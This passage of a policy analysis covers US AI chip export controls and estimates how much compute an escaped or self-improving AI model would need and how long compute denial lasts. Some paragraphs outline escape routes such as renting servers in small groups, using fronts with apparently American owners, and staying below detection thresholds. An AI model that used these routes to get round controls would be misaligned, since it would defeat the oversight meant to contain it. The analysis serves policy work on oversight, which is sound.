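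Chinese designers also need a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. In January 2025 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how foundries should check what they were making. A foundry must now presume that an advanced processor belongs to the most restricted group. BIS (2026) later listed three ways to overcome this presumption, which depend on whether the designer or the company that packages the chip has official approval, or whether the designer meets certain criteria. An exporter normally needs a licence only if the product is above the limit, but a foundry needs one unless it can show that the product is below it.

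The Biden administration's last and most ambitious rule was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 close allies and quotas for most other countries. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, about 1,700 H100s, would have been exempt. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists the rule's other parts, including the first control on the weights of advanced AI models.

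Exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The older limits for China stayed in force. BIS also warned data-centre operators that training AI models for Chinese companies could lead to penalties if the models might help with weapons or military intelligence. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

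### The gap and the decision on the H200

Because the limits on exports to China stayed the same while Nvidia's chips got faster, the gap between what American and Chinese companies could buy grew. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip on sale in the United States with that of the best chip Nvidia could export to China. They found a gap of 23.6x under what they call the 2025 rules, although the performance limits behind this figure date from October 2023. The same method can be used to calculate the gap at earlier dates.

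| Date | Best Nvidia chip | Best exportable chip | Gap in TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | H100 (15,832) | H800 (about the same) | 1x |
| Early 2024 | H100 (15,832) | H20 (about 2,370) | 6.7x |
| Late 2024 | B200 (36,000) | H20 | 15x |
| 2025 | B300 (about 56,000) | H20 | 23.6x |
| After the H200 decision | B300 | H200 (15,832) | 3.54x |

For a few months in 2025, the real gap was even larger. In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and did not start granting those licences until the summer.

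The last row follows from a change of policy. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the government. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. The rule that followed, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, did not raise the limit of 4,800. It replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter also has to show that:

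- sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of the TPP that it has shipped to American customers in the same model of chip;
- the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them;
- the buyer is not military, and will check who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment.

Some of this resembles the 1990s, when officials set the limit slightly above what manufacturers were about to sell. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a per cent below the new threshold. The laboratory test is new, since nobody had to measure a computer's speed under MTOPS. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. That supports the earlier suspicion that a low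 number of refusals is a poor guide to how strict a control is.

The cap of one half only loosely limits the number of chips, because it is based on every chip of that model shipped to American customers since the model went on sale. A company that has shipped a million of them at home can ask to export half a million, which would be enough for several of the world's largest data centres.

These changes reversed the pattern of the 1990s, when officials repeatedly raised the limits to keep up with the market, so buyers in China were never far behind for long. From 2022 to 2025, BIS kept the main limit unchanged and closed loopholes, and buyers in China fell further behind until the government chose to narrow the gap. In the rule, the government justifies its decision on the H200 by the benefits of American leadership in AI. It was not forced into the decision by large numbers of products it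 could not control.

A gap in TPP per chip overstates the disadvantage, since a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues also compared TPP per dollar, and found that the B300 offered 5.16 times as much as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. If price-performance grows by 40 per cent a year, these gaps equal nearly five and nearly three years of progress, respectively. Using many slow chips costs somewhat more than this comparison suggests, because they need more electricity, space and networking.

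These figures assume that the controls work and that no other country makes comparable chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip they discuss. But Huawei and its Chinese competitors can't make many chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that companies like Huawei had 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025 and would have 2.2 per cent by 2027. The number of chips is therefore probably a tighter constraint on China than the quality of its best one, which is why large sales of the H200 would matter.

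### A cap on rented computing power

None of these limits clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. A commenter pointed this out after the first rule, and BIS wrote in 2023 that it shared the concern. In the following years, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies built data centres there to supply computing power to China, and some of the chips were probably smuggled into China. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to buy chips, but this did not restrict renting them.

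On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. An interim final rule applies while officials collect comments and may still change it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in certain countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the controlled chips involved. The countries are Macau and the 22 places under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of these places.

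The rule anticipates several ways around the cap:

- **Several sites.** Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- **Middlemen.** The cap includes computing power that reaches a Chinese company through another customer, for example one that trains a model on its behalf.
- **Later changes.** An operator needs permission if it starts to serve such customers after the chips have arrived.
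- **Ignorance.** If a data centre can't or won't explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use.

Data centres that already supply more than the cap have 90 days to get a licence. The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks. BIS also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where certain approved companies are exempt. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

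The rule has two important gaps. It covers exports, so it does not reach computing power rented inside the United States. It also covers only chips on the control list, which leaves out gaming cards below 4,800.

The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. Yet BIS now maintains that part of the restriction has existed since 2023. It argues that a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power is the company for which the chips were exported, but a court might disagree.

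### How the cap ages

BIS set the cap as a fixed number, so the hardware that reaches it will get smaller and cheaper every year. The H100 and the B300, released about three years apart, already show the effect:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 214 B300s

The H100s would cost about $20 million at Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each. The GB300, a close relative of the B300, offers 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar by Epoch's figures, so the same TPP would cost about $8.5 million in the newer chips. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 40 per cent a year, that TPP will cost about $1.6 million five years later. These prices are for the chips alone and predate the shortages of 2026.

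Even today's chip count depends on which data sheet is used. The National Law Review's article rates the B300 at 54,000 and gets 223 chips, while the gap calculated by Del Sozzo and colleagues implies a rating of about 56,000. Three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would fall just under the cap at the lower rating and just over it at the higher one.

WilmerHale calls the cap "notably low", since the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence. An installation at the cap would also be hard to spot. 758 H100s fill 95 servers, which draw about one megawatt before cooling, and BIS had earlier told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. With B300s, the chips alone would need less than a quarter of a megawatt. As more customers reach the cap with ordinary orders, officials will have more applications to read and more small sites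 to check, the same problem that led their predecessors to raise the MTOPS limits.

Meanwhile, better algorithms let a customer train more capable models under the same cap. On 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 30 per cent of peak speed, a customer with that much computing power would need about three years to repeat GPT-4's training run. But Gemma 2 27B reached a similar score with a tenth as much compute, and the same customer could train it in about three and a half months. Over time, the cap therefore allows fewer chips and less spending, but more capable models.

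BIS did not design the cap to stop anyone from running a model that already exists. If one copy of a model needs a few dozen H100s, the cap allows some 20 or 30 copies. The customer checks also screen for Chinese ownership, so an AI system that rented chips through a company with apparently American owners would pass that check.

### Fixed limits or moving ones

The choice between a fixed limit and one that moves with the frontier depends on what the government wants to achieve. Before 2022 the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies, and let them have older products. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" and said it no longer suited the circumstances. The new aim was "as large a lead as possible". A fixed limit serves that aim well, because each faster chip widens the lead without a new rule.

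A fixed limit also makes more sense if the danger depends on what a system can do rather than on who has the best one, because a limit that rises with the market eventually allows any given amount of computing power. Without scheduled increases, manufacturers also have fewer opportunities to press officials with optimistic forecasts, as they did in 2001.

A fixed limit gradually covers products that are harmless or impossible to track, such as gaming cards. It may also encourage the target country to build its own industry. BIS conceded in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill the gap, and companies warned that foreign customers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. Once Chinese factories can make large numbers of chips as good as the limit allows, the limit reduces American companies' sales without denying China anything.

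A limit that moves with the frontier avoids much of this and gives the target less reason to pay for inferior chips of its own. The one-half cap in the January 2026 rule already works somewhat this way, since a company may export more as its American sales rise. But the 21,000 figure is fixed, and the 3.54x gap has presumably started to widen again now that Nvidia is shipping its Rubin chips.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that either approach can preserve a lead for long, and think investment in research protects a lead better. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. The example shows that technology eventually spreads, but it is less useful for judging a policy that aims only to gain a few years, because a control that fails in the end can still cause a valuable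 delay.

A limit that rises with the best chips keeps the target country behind by a constant ratio. Suppose that BIS always let China buy chips with a third of the best chip's performance per dollar. If performance per dollar improved by 40 per cent a year, Chinese buyers would stay a little over three years behind in hardware, and every capability would still become affordable to them after that delay. A fixed limit can widen the gap, but only while nobody else sells them faster chips and they can't make up the difference by using more slow ones. BIS has promised to review its thresholds regularly and accepts that some may need to change, but it has not said what would make it raise them.

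## How much computing power a capable model would need

A model trying to improve itself needs enough compute to run at least one copy of itself, to run enough copies to do a dangerous amount of work, and to train and test a stronger successor. One copy fits on a handful of chips, so controls may fail to stop a model from running long before they fail to stop it from building a successor. The compute needed for the successor is very uncertain, and estimates differ by a factor of about ten million.

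Self-replication evaluations test whether a model has the skill to set itself up on new machines, but they reveal little about how much hardware it would need afterwards.

### Running one copy

The minimum hardware for one copy depends mainly on memory. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, takes up 500 GB:

10¹² parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 GB

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least seven, which leaves 60 GB for the record of the current conversation and other working data. With 16-bit parameters, the same model takes 2,000 GB, or 25 H100s, close to the few dozen chips Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the index price of October 2026, renting an eight-chip server costs about $22 an hour, or $190,000 a year, which many small companies could afford.

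Seven H100s can do far more arithmetic than one copy of the model can use, because they can't read its weights from memory fast enough. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes round figures from the researcher Jacob Cannell for GPUs of about 2022. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Each GPU can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but read only about 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. If the model uses all its weights for every token, each token takes 2 × 10¹² operations, and seven GPUs could do the arithmetic for 3,500 tokens a second. But they also have to read all 500 GB of weights for each token, which they can do only 14 times a second, so the processors would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

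A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it reads less data from memory. If it used the same share as Llama 4 Maverick, it would read about 21 GB per token, and the seven GPUs could generate about 330 tokens a second. It would still need enough memory to hold all 500 GB. Seven H100s are the minimum only for running the model at a useful speed, since someone who accepts much slower answers can keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory.

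The amount of memory a dollar buys grows by only about 9 per cent a year, so the cost of holding a model of fixed size falls slowly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. The 500 GB model is about sixteen times too large for one RTX 5090 gaming card, and at 9 per cent a year, memory would take 32 years to become sixteen times cheaper.

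The model size needed for a given capability falls much faster than that. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out within eight months of Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with less than half as many parameters. If the size needed halved every year, a model as good as the 500 GB one would fit on a gaming card after a little over four years, even if memory never got cheaper. The real saving is smaller, because the smaller Qwen model needs far more tokens for its answers.

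An escaped model doesn't automatically benefit from this trend, because its weights stay the same size. It would have to train a smaller version of itself, which takes compute, or wait for someone else to publish a better design.

### Running enough copies to matter

Each additional agent (a running instance of a model with its own task) needs much less memory than the first, because agents can share one set of weights. Each needs separate memory only for the record of its work. An eight-chip server has 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB after the weights. In Epoch AI's example of a smaller model, a record of 20,000 tokens took 15 gibibytes. With records of that size, the server has room for eight agents, or about 87 if engineers could compress the records tenfold.

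The processors would be fast enough for either number of agents. They read the weights once and use them for every agent's next token, so on Cannell's figures arithmetic would become the limit only at about 250 agents. Memory therefore limits both how large a model a server can hold and how many agents it can run.

How many agents it takes to be dangerous depends on what they are doing. A single agent could break into a poorly protected company, but AI research seems to take many more. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any given moment in August 2026, on its main internal platform alone. If each used a trillion-parameter model like the one above, the hardware would depend heavily on how well engineers compressed the records:

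| Agents per server | Servers for 30,000 agents | Power, without cooling | Price of the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,750 | 38 megawatts | $780 million |
| 87 | 345 | 3.5 megawatts | $72 million |

Officials would almost certainly notice the larger installation, but the smaller one would look like an ordinary commercial data centre. A model could also rent the servers in small groups from many companies.

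The 30,000 agents don't show that this number is enough for a model to improve itself, because people still direct the work and the agents can run experiments on Anthropic's computers, which an escaped model could not. Anthropic rates its research on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic's Claude "leads" a piece of work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. Anthropic found no work at the top level, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and then build, test and deploy the solution without anyone's help.

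### Estimates based on the human brain

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* points out that nobody can calculate whether a given set of computers is enough for self-improving AI. Nuclear engineers can do a similar calculation for uranium, working out whether a given quantity in a given arrangement will start a chain reaction. The paper's author considers a single Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, almost certainly safe and thinks the ten largest supercomputers could almost certainly run an extremely powerful AI, which leaves an enormous range of uncertainty in between.

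The brain offers one way to narrow the range, since it achieves human intelligence with a limited amount of computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways to estimate that amount after consulting more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to a method that counts signals between brain cells. These signals, called spikes, pass through connections called synapses:

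synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ × 0.1 to 1 × 1 to 100 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Other methods scale up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, or set an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the physics of computation. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the first figure is equivalent to about one H100 and the second to about a million.

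These numbers apply only if somebody has the right software, which may be very hard to create. They also assume enough memory and leave out the computing power needed for training. Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. It is also easier to argue that some amount of compute is enough than that a smaller amount would fail, so his estimates don't establish a minimum.

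Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a lower estimate. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a better count than 10¹⁵. He also thinks they carry about 0.1 spikes per second and that one FLOP per spike is plenty. He would cut the result by perhaps another factor of 100, because a programmer can use the brain's methods without imitating its cells, but he doesn't justify that factor. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 gaming card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

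Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with this card could run a human-level AI at human speed. He defines "human-level" as able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he assumes that programmers have had about three years to improve the method after it becomes widely known. He also quotes an even lower estimate of the computing power needed, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, who wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995.

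Memory is the weakest part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 GB of information, partly by comparing a tenth of the cortex with a language model. In 2024 he raised this to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, but he left his probabilities unchanged. 100 GB is about three times the memory of even the newer RTX 5090, and an RTX 4090 could read that much data only ten times a second, compared with 100 times for the original 10 GB. Byrnes anticipates this objection and answers that people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

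One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that a gaming card reaches its rated speed only on dense grids of numbers, while brain activity is sparse, with few connections in use at once. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 300 H100s, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers that at least 3,000 times too high and suspects that some of the forecasters assumed no important new algorithms. He admits that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is a missing principle of intelligence.

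The size of an existing model's weights is a better guide to how much computing power it needs than estimates based on the brain. The brain estimates are useful mainly because they suggest how far algorithms could still improve. If Byrnes is right, a limit on the number of chips a person may own could prevent someone from running a dangerous AI only if it also covered ordinary gaming computers.

### Training a successor

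Byrnes also compares the compute a mind needs to learn with the compute it uses afterward. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so learning takes about 20 times as much compute as a year of work. The writer Holden Karnofsky put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Current models fall between these figures. Qwen2.5-72B trained on 18 trillion tokens, and each token takes three times as much compute in training as in use. If one copy writes 50 tokens a second without a break, training took about 34,000 times as much compute as running that copy for a year.

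At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, running a model for a year takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Byrnes's ratio then implies that training takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/300 of the compute used in GPT-4's final training run. Karnofsky's ratio implies that training takes about 10³⁰ FLOP.

The final training run uses only part of the computing power needed to develop a new model, because developers first run many experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. If the same was true of GPT-4, developing it took about ten times as much computing power as the final run.

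| Basis of the estimate | Compute | Time on 1,000 H100s at 30 per cent of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's ratio of 20 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 2.5 days |
| GPT-4, final run only | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 years |
| GPT-4 with experiments | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 22 years |
| Karnofsky's ratio of several hundred million | 10³⁰ FLOP | 100,000 years |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about ten million, and neither describes anything anyone has built. The two GPT-4 figures rest on firmer evidence, but they describe a model that was outdated by 2026. A successor to a current model could need more compute because it has to be more capable, or less because algorithms have improved.

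A model might also improve through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further and takes far less compute than a full training run. Byrnes thinks fine-tuning an AGI would be about as risky as training one from scratch, and he expects trained weights to leak eventually, so he doubts that the true training ratio matters much to governments. That seems too strong when the aim is to stop a model from improving itself, because nobody knows how much a model can improve through fine-tuning alone.

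### Whether experiments limit AI research

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and measuring the results. If AI agents could think a thousand times faster than people but had no more chips for experiments than people do, they might spend most of their time waiting for results. But a model with little computing power could still make rapid progress if better thinking can replace most experiments.

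Opinions differ widely on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos, one of the company's models, made them about four times as productive, and the company judged that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that 5x would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of the researchers' speed, that power is 0.19 on Anthropic's figure and 0.43 on Redwood's. Making researchers a thousand times as fast would then make progress about 4 times as fast on Anthropic's figure and 20 times as fast on Redwood's.

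The same powers give a rough estimate of how much denying compute could slow progress. Suppose experiments account for the rest of progress, so that the powers for researchers and compute add up to one. A model with research labour equal to a large laboratory's but a thousandth of its compute for experiments would then progress at about a fiftieth of the laboratory's pace on the Redwood author's figure, and less than a two-hundredth on Anthropic's. This assumes that thinking can always replace some compute. If certain experiments are indispensable, the model would progress even more slowly.

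A large share of spending doesn't prove that experiments are necessary, since laboratories may run them because they can afford to. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of their co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier used prices and spending to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but the results were inconclusive. AI may also need fewer experiments if it chooses them well. In Anthropic's tests, which the paper cites, Mythos made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

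Reproducing known results takes less computing power than finding new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. An escaped model could use published improvements without repeating the failed experiments behind them, although it would still need computing power to apply them to itself.

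Cunningham and colleagues study when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in training compute or the number of human researchers. That is close to the situation of a model whose access to chips governments have managed to freeze. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, but each discovery may also make the next one harder. The acceleration sustains itself if

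return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. The paper assumes both have grown about 3x a year, so the return is 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so the last term is 6.5. Each additional point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

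Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold for self-sustaining progress over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive. The paper concludes that progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback is getting stronger.

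This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At 6x a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for training, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, which is roughly the paper's estimate of the current gain. At 10x, a higher estimate listed in the paper, the threshold is about 7 per cent, and AI progress would already sustain its own acceleration. But the fourfold productivity gain is the staff's own estimate and is probably too high. Research effort may also have grown faster than 3x recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

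Even above the threshold, acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that step, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that stop when some part of the work is too hard to automate. Below the threshold, a model with fixed compute would still improve, but more and more slowly.

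The paper also discusses Gundlach's finding that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly with large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once a developer had too little compute to use them, and a model confined to a small cluster would soon reach a limit. But researchers may have found these improvements because their growing budgets gave them a reason to look for methods that suit large runs. A model confined to a small cluster would look for methods that suit small runs, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

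### Observations that would narrow the range

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute its teams get, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the people with AI agents to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If extra agents produced steady gains without extra experimental compute, controls on large clusters would offer much less protection against a self-improving model.

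Laboratories could also publish how they divide their spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. There are no public figures for spending on running agents, and few for the training compute of models released since 2024. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether algorithmic efficiency is growing 3x or 10x a year, a difference large enough to reverse the paper's conclusion about self-sustaining progress.

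None of these figures would test the lowest estimates, which depend on algorithms that don't exist yet. Those estimates would gain support if a model learned a difficult skill from about as much experience as a person needs, on hardware that a person can buy. By comparison, Qwen2.5-72B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which is more than 11,000 years of text at 50 tokens a second.

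## Estimating how many years denial lasts

Suppose that training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today, and that governments can stop any group they distrust from spending more than $1 million on computing power. Denial then works until the same capability costs a thousandth as much. The number of years depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve:

T = ln(P ÷ B) ÷ (ln h + ln a)

T is the denial period in years, P is today's cost of the dangerous capability, and B is the most an actor can spend before somebody stops it. Chip price-performance grows by a factor of h each year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a. The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition.

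The formula follows from the yearly fall in cost. The cost is P ÷ (h × a) after one year and P ÷ (h × a)^T after T years. Denial ends when the cost falls to B, so (h × a)^T = P ÷ B. Taking logarithms of both sides gives T × (ln h + ln a) = ln(P ÷ B).

Only the ratio of P to B matters. A capability that costs $10 billion, with a limit of $10 million, takes as long to become affordable as any other with a ratio of 1,000. For that ratio, ln(P ÷ B) is 6.91. With h = 1.49, the growth in Epoch AI's measure of recent AI chips, ln h is 0.40.

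| Algorithmic progress per year | ln a | Denial period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.3 years |
| 1.6x | 0.47 | 8.0 years |
| 3x | 1.10 | 4.6 years |
| 6x | 1.79 | 3.2 years |
| 16x | 2.77 | 2.2 years |
| 60x | 4.09 | 1.5 years |

The two fastest rates describe how quickly followers catch up with an existing model, which they can copy from. In this example, denial might therefore last three to five years if nobody has yet trained the dangerous model, but only about two years once somebody has.

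### What the formula assumes

The formula treats both rates as constant, but chips improve in jumps, and renting them became more expensive in 2026. These irregularities mostly average out over ten years, but they can change the answer considerably over two.

Progress could also slow as it approaches a physical limit. Epoch AI allowed for this in a 2023 model that forecasts when AI could transform the economy. The model caps the gains from specialised chip design at 250-fold. It also caps the total gain from algorithms, at a level that varies between simulations and has a median of about 160,000-fold.

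A limit on how much algorithms can improve lengthens denial only if it is fairly low. Suppose better algorithms could cut the computing needed by at most another factor of 100. Cheaper chips would then have to supply the remaining factor of ten, and if algorithms improve 3x a year, T would rise from 4.6 to 5.8 years. If the limit were a factor of ten, T would be 11.5 years. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests much more room for improvement. It estimates that a person's brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime, and it extrapolates from earlier models that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If the brain's calculations are about as useful as a computer's, algorithms could still improve at least 100,000-fold, which would take more than ten years at 3x a year.

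The estimate also assumes that governments know P. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) concludes that the developers who spend the most on compute will probably discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments may therefore learn P only after one of these developers has paid it, recognised the danger and reported it.

The formula also treats money as the only barrier. A group with $1 million still has to find a seller, electricity, training data and skilled engineers, and then wait weeks or months for the training run to finish. Leaving out these barriers makes T too short. But a group that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, so T can also be far too long.

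B may not stay fixed either. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5x a year over the last decade. If an actor's undetected spending grew as fast, we would add ln 2.5 to the two terms in the denominator, and T at 3x a year would fall from 4.6 to 2.9 years. A hidden group could hardly keep pace with the whole industry for long, though an AI system that earned money and spent it on more chips might do so for a while.

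Many controls limit operations or chips instead of money. Cheaper hardware doesn't help an actor who stays within such a limit, so ln h drops out:

T = ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln a

If a capability today takes a thousand times as much compute as the limit allows, denial lasts 6.3 years when algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, 3.9 years at a factor of 6, and 1.7 years at a factor of 60. Without algorithmic progress, denial would last as long as officials could enforce the limit. Enforcement gets harder each year because chip prices fall. After 6.3 years, the hardware needed to reach the limit costs only a twelfth as much as it does today.

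### Which number matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes. The starting point is the same case with algorithms improving 3x a year.

| Change | Denial period |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 years |
| Chips stop getting cheaper | 6.3 years |
| Algorithms stop improving | 17.3 years |
| The capability costs $10 billion | 6.2 years |
| The spending limit is $100,000 | 6.2 years |

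Stopping all progress in chips adds less than two years to how long denial lasts, while stopping all progress in algorithms adds almost thirteen. Lowering the spending limit tenfold requires a government to find much smaller purchases, but adds only a year and a half. If the spending required falls 60-fold a year, the same change adds six months.

For a given capability, the rate of algorithmic progress matters most, but uncertainty about P is a bigger problem for predicting a date. Estimates of the compute needed to train a self-improving model's successor differ by a factor of about ten million. That changes T by almost eleven years if the rate of algorithmic progress is 3x, and by three and a half years if it is 60x.

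For a model that already exists, P is the cost of its next step. An eight-chip server that can run one copy of a trillion-parameter model rents for about $190,000 a year, which is below the $1 million limit, so T is negative and denial has already failed. Running 30,000 copies for AI research would take at least $72 million worth of H100s, even if engineers could compress each copy's working records tenfold. If the model can replace itself with more efficient versions and the cost falls 3x a year, T is 2.9 years, or 3.6 if the price of memory determines how fast the cost falls.

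### A model that speeds up algorithmic research

So far the rates have come from research led by people. A capable model could do some of this research itself. Suppose it makes three years of algorithmic progress happen in one. Where efficiency grew 3x a year, it now grows 3 × 3 × 3, or 27x, which is the same as multiplying ln a by three:

T = 6.91 ÷ (0.40 + 3 × 1.10) ≈ 1.9 years

The denial period falls from 4.6 years to 1.9. A gradual speed-up has a similar effect. If research starts at today's pace and the pace doubles every year, the denial period is about 2.3 years.

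Whether a model could keep this up on a fixed number of chips is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the main objection, that research needs compute for experiments. A brilliant model could design more efficient experiments, but eventually there would be little waste left to remove. Each new discovery would still take more experiments than the last, so progress would slow.

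The objection is more convincing over ten years than over two. In the example, the model has to keep up the tripled pace for less than two years and make algorithms about 475 times as efficient. If it kept up that pace for only one year and then fell back to 3x, T would still be 3.1 years.

The denied actor also needs access to the research results. A company whose model finds better algorithms may keep them secret, and then a rival's costs don't fall until somebody leaks or rediscovers them. An escaped model that does its own research doesn't have to wait for this, but it has far fewer chips for experiments than a large company.

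### Why chips are harder to speed up

New chips have to be made in factories, so they spread more slowly than new algorithms, which can spread in an afternoon. Barnett calls chipmaking one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. The factories also depend on a few suppliers. For this reason, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that stopping the production of new AI chips would be simple. Whether or not governments would agree to stop production, an escaped model could hardly build a chip factory in secret.

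There are ways to get more from hardware without a new manufacturing process, however, and they test how much protection factories give:

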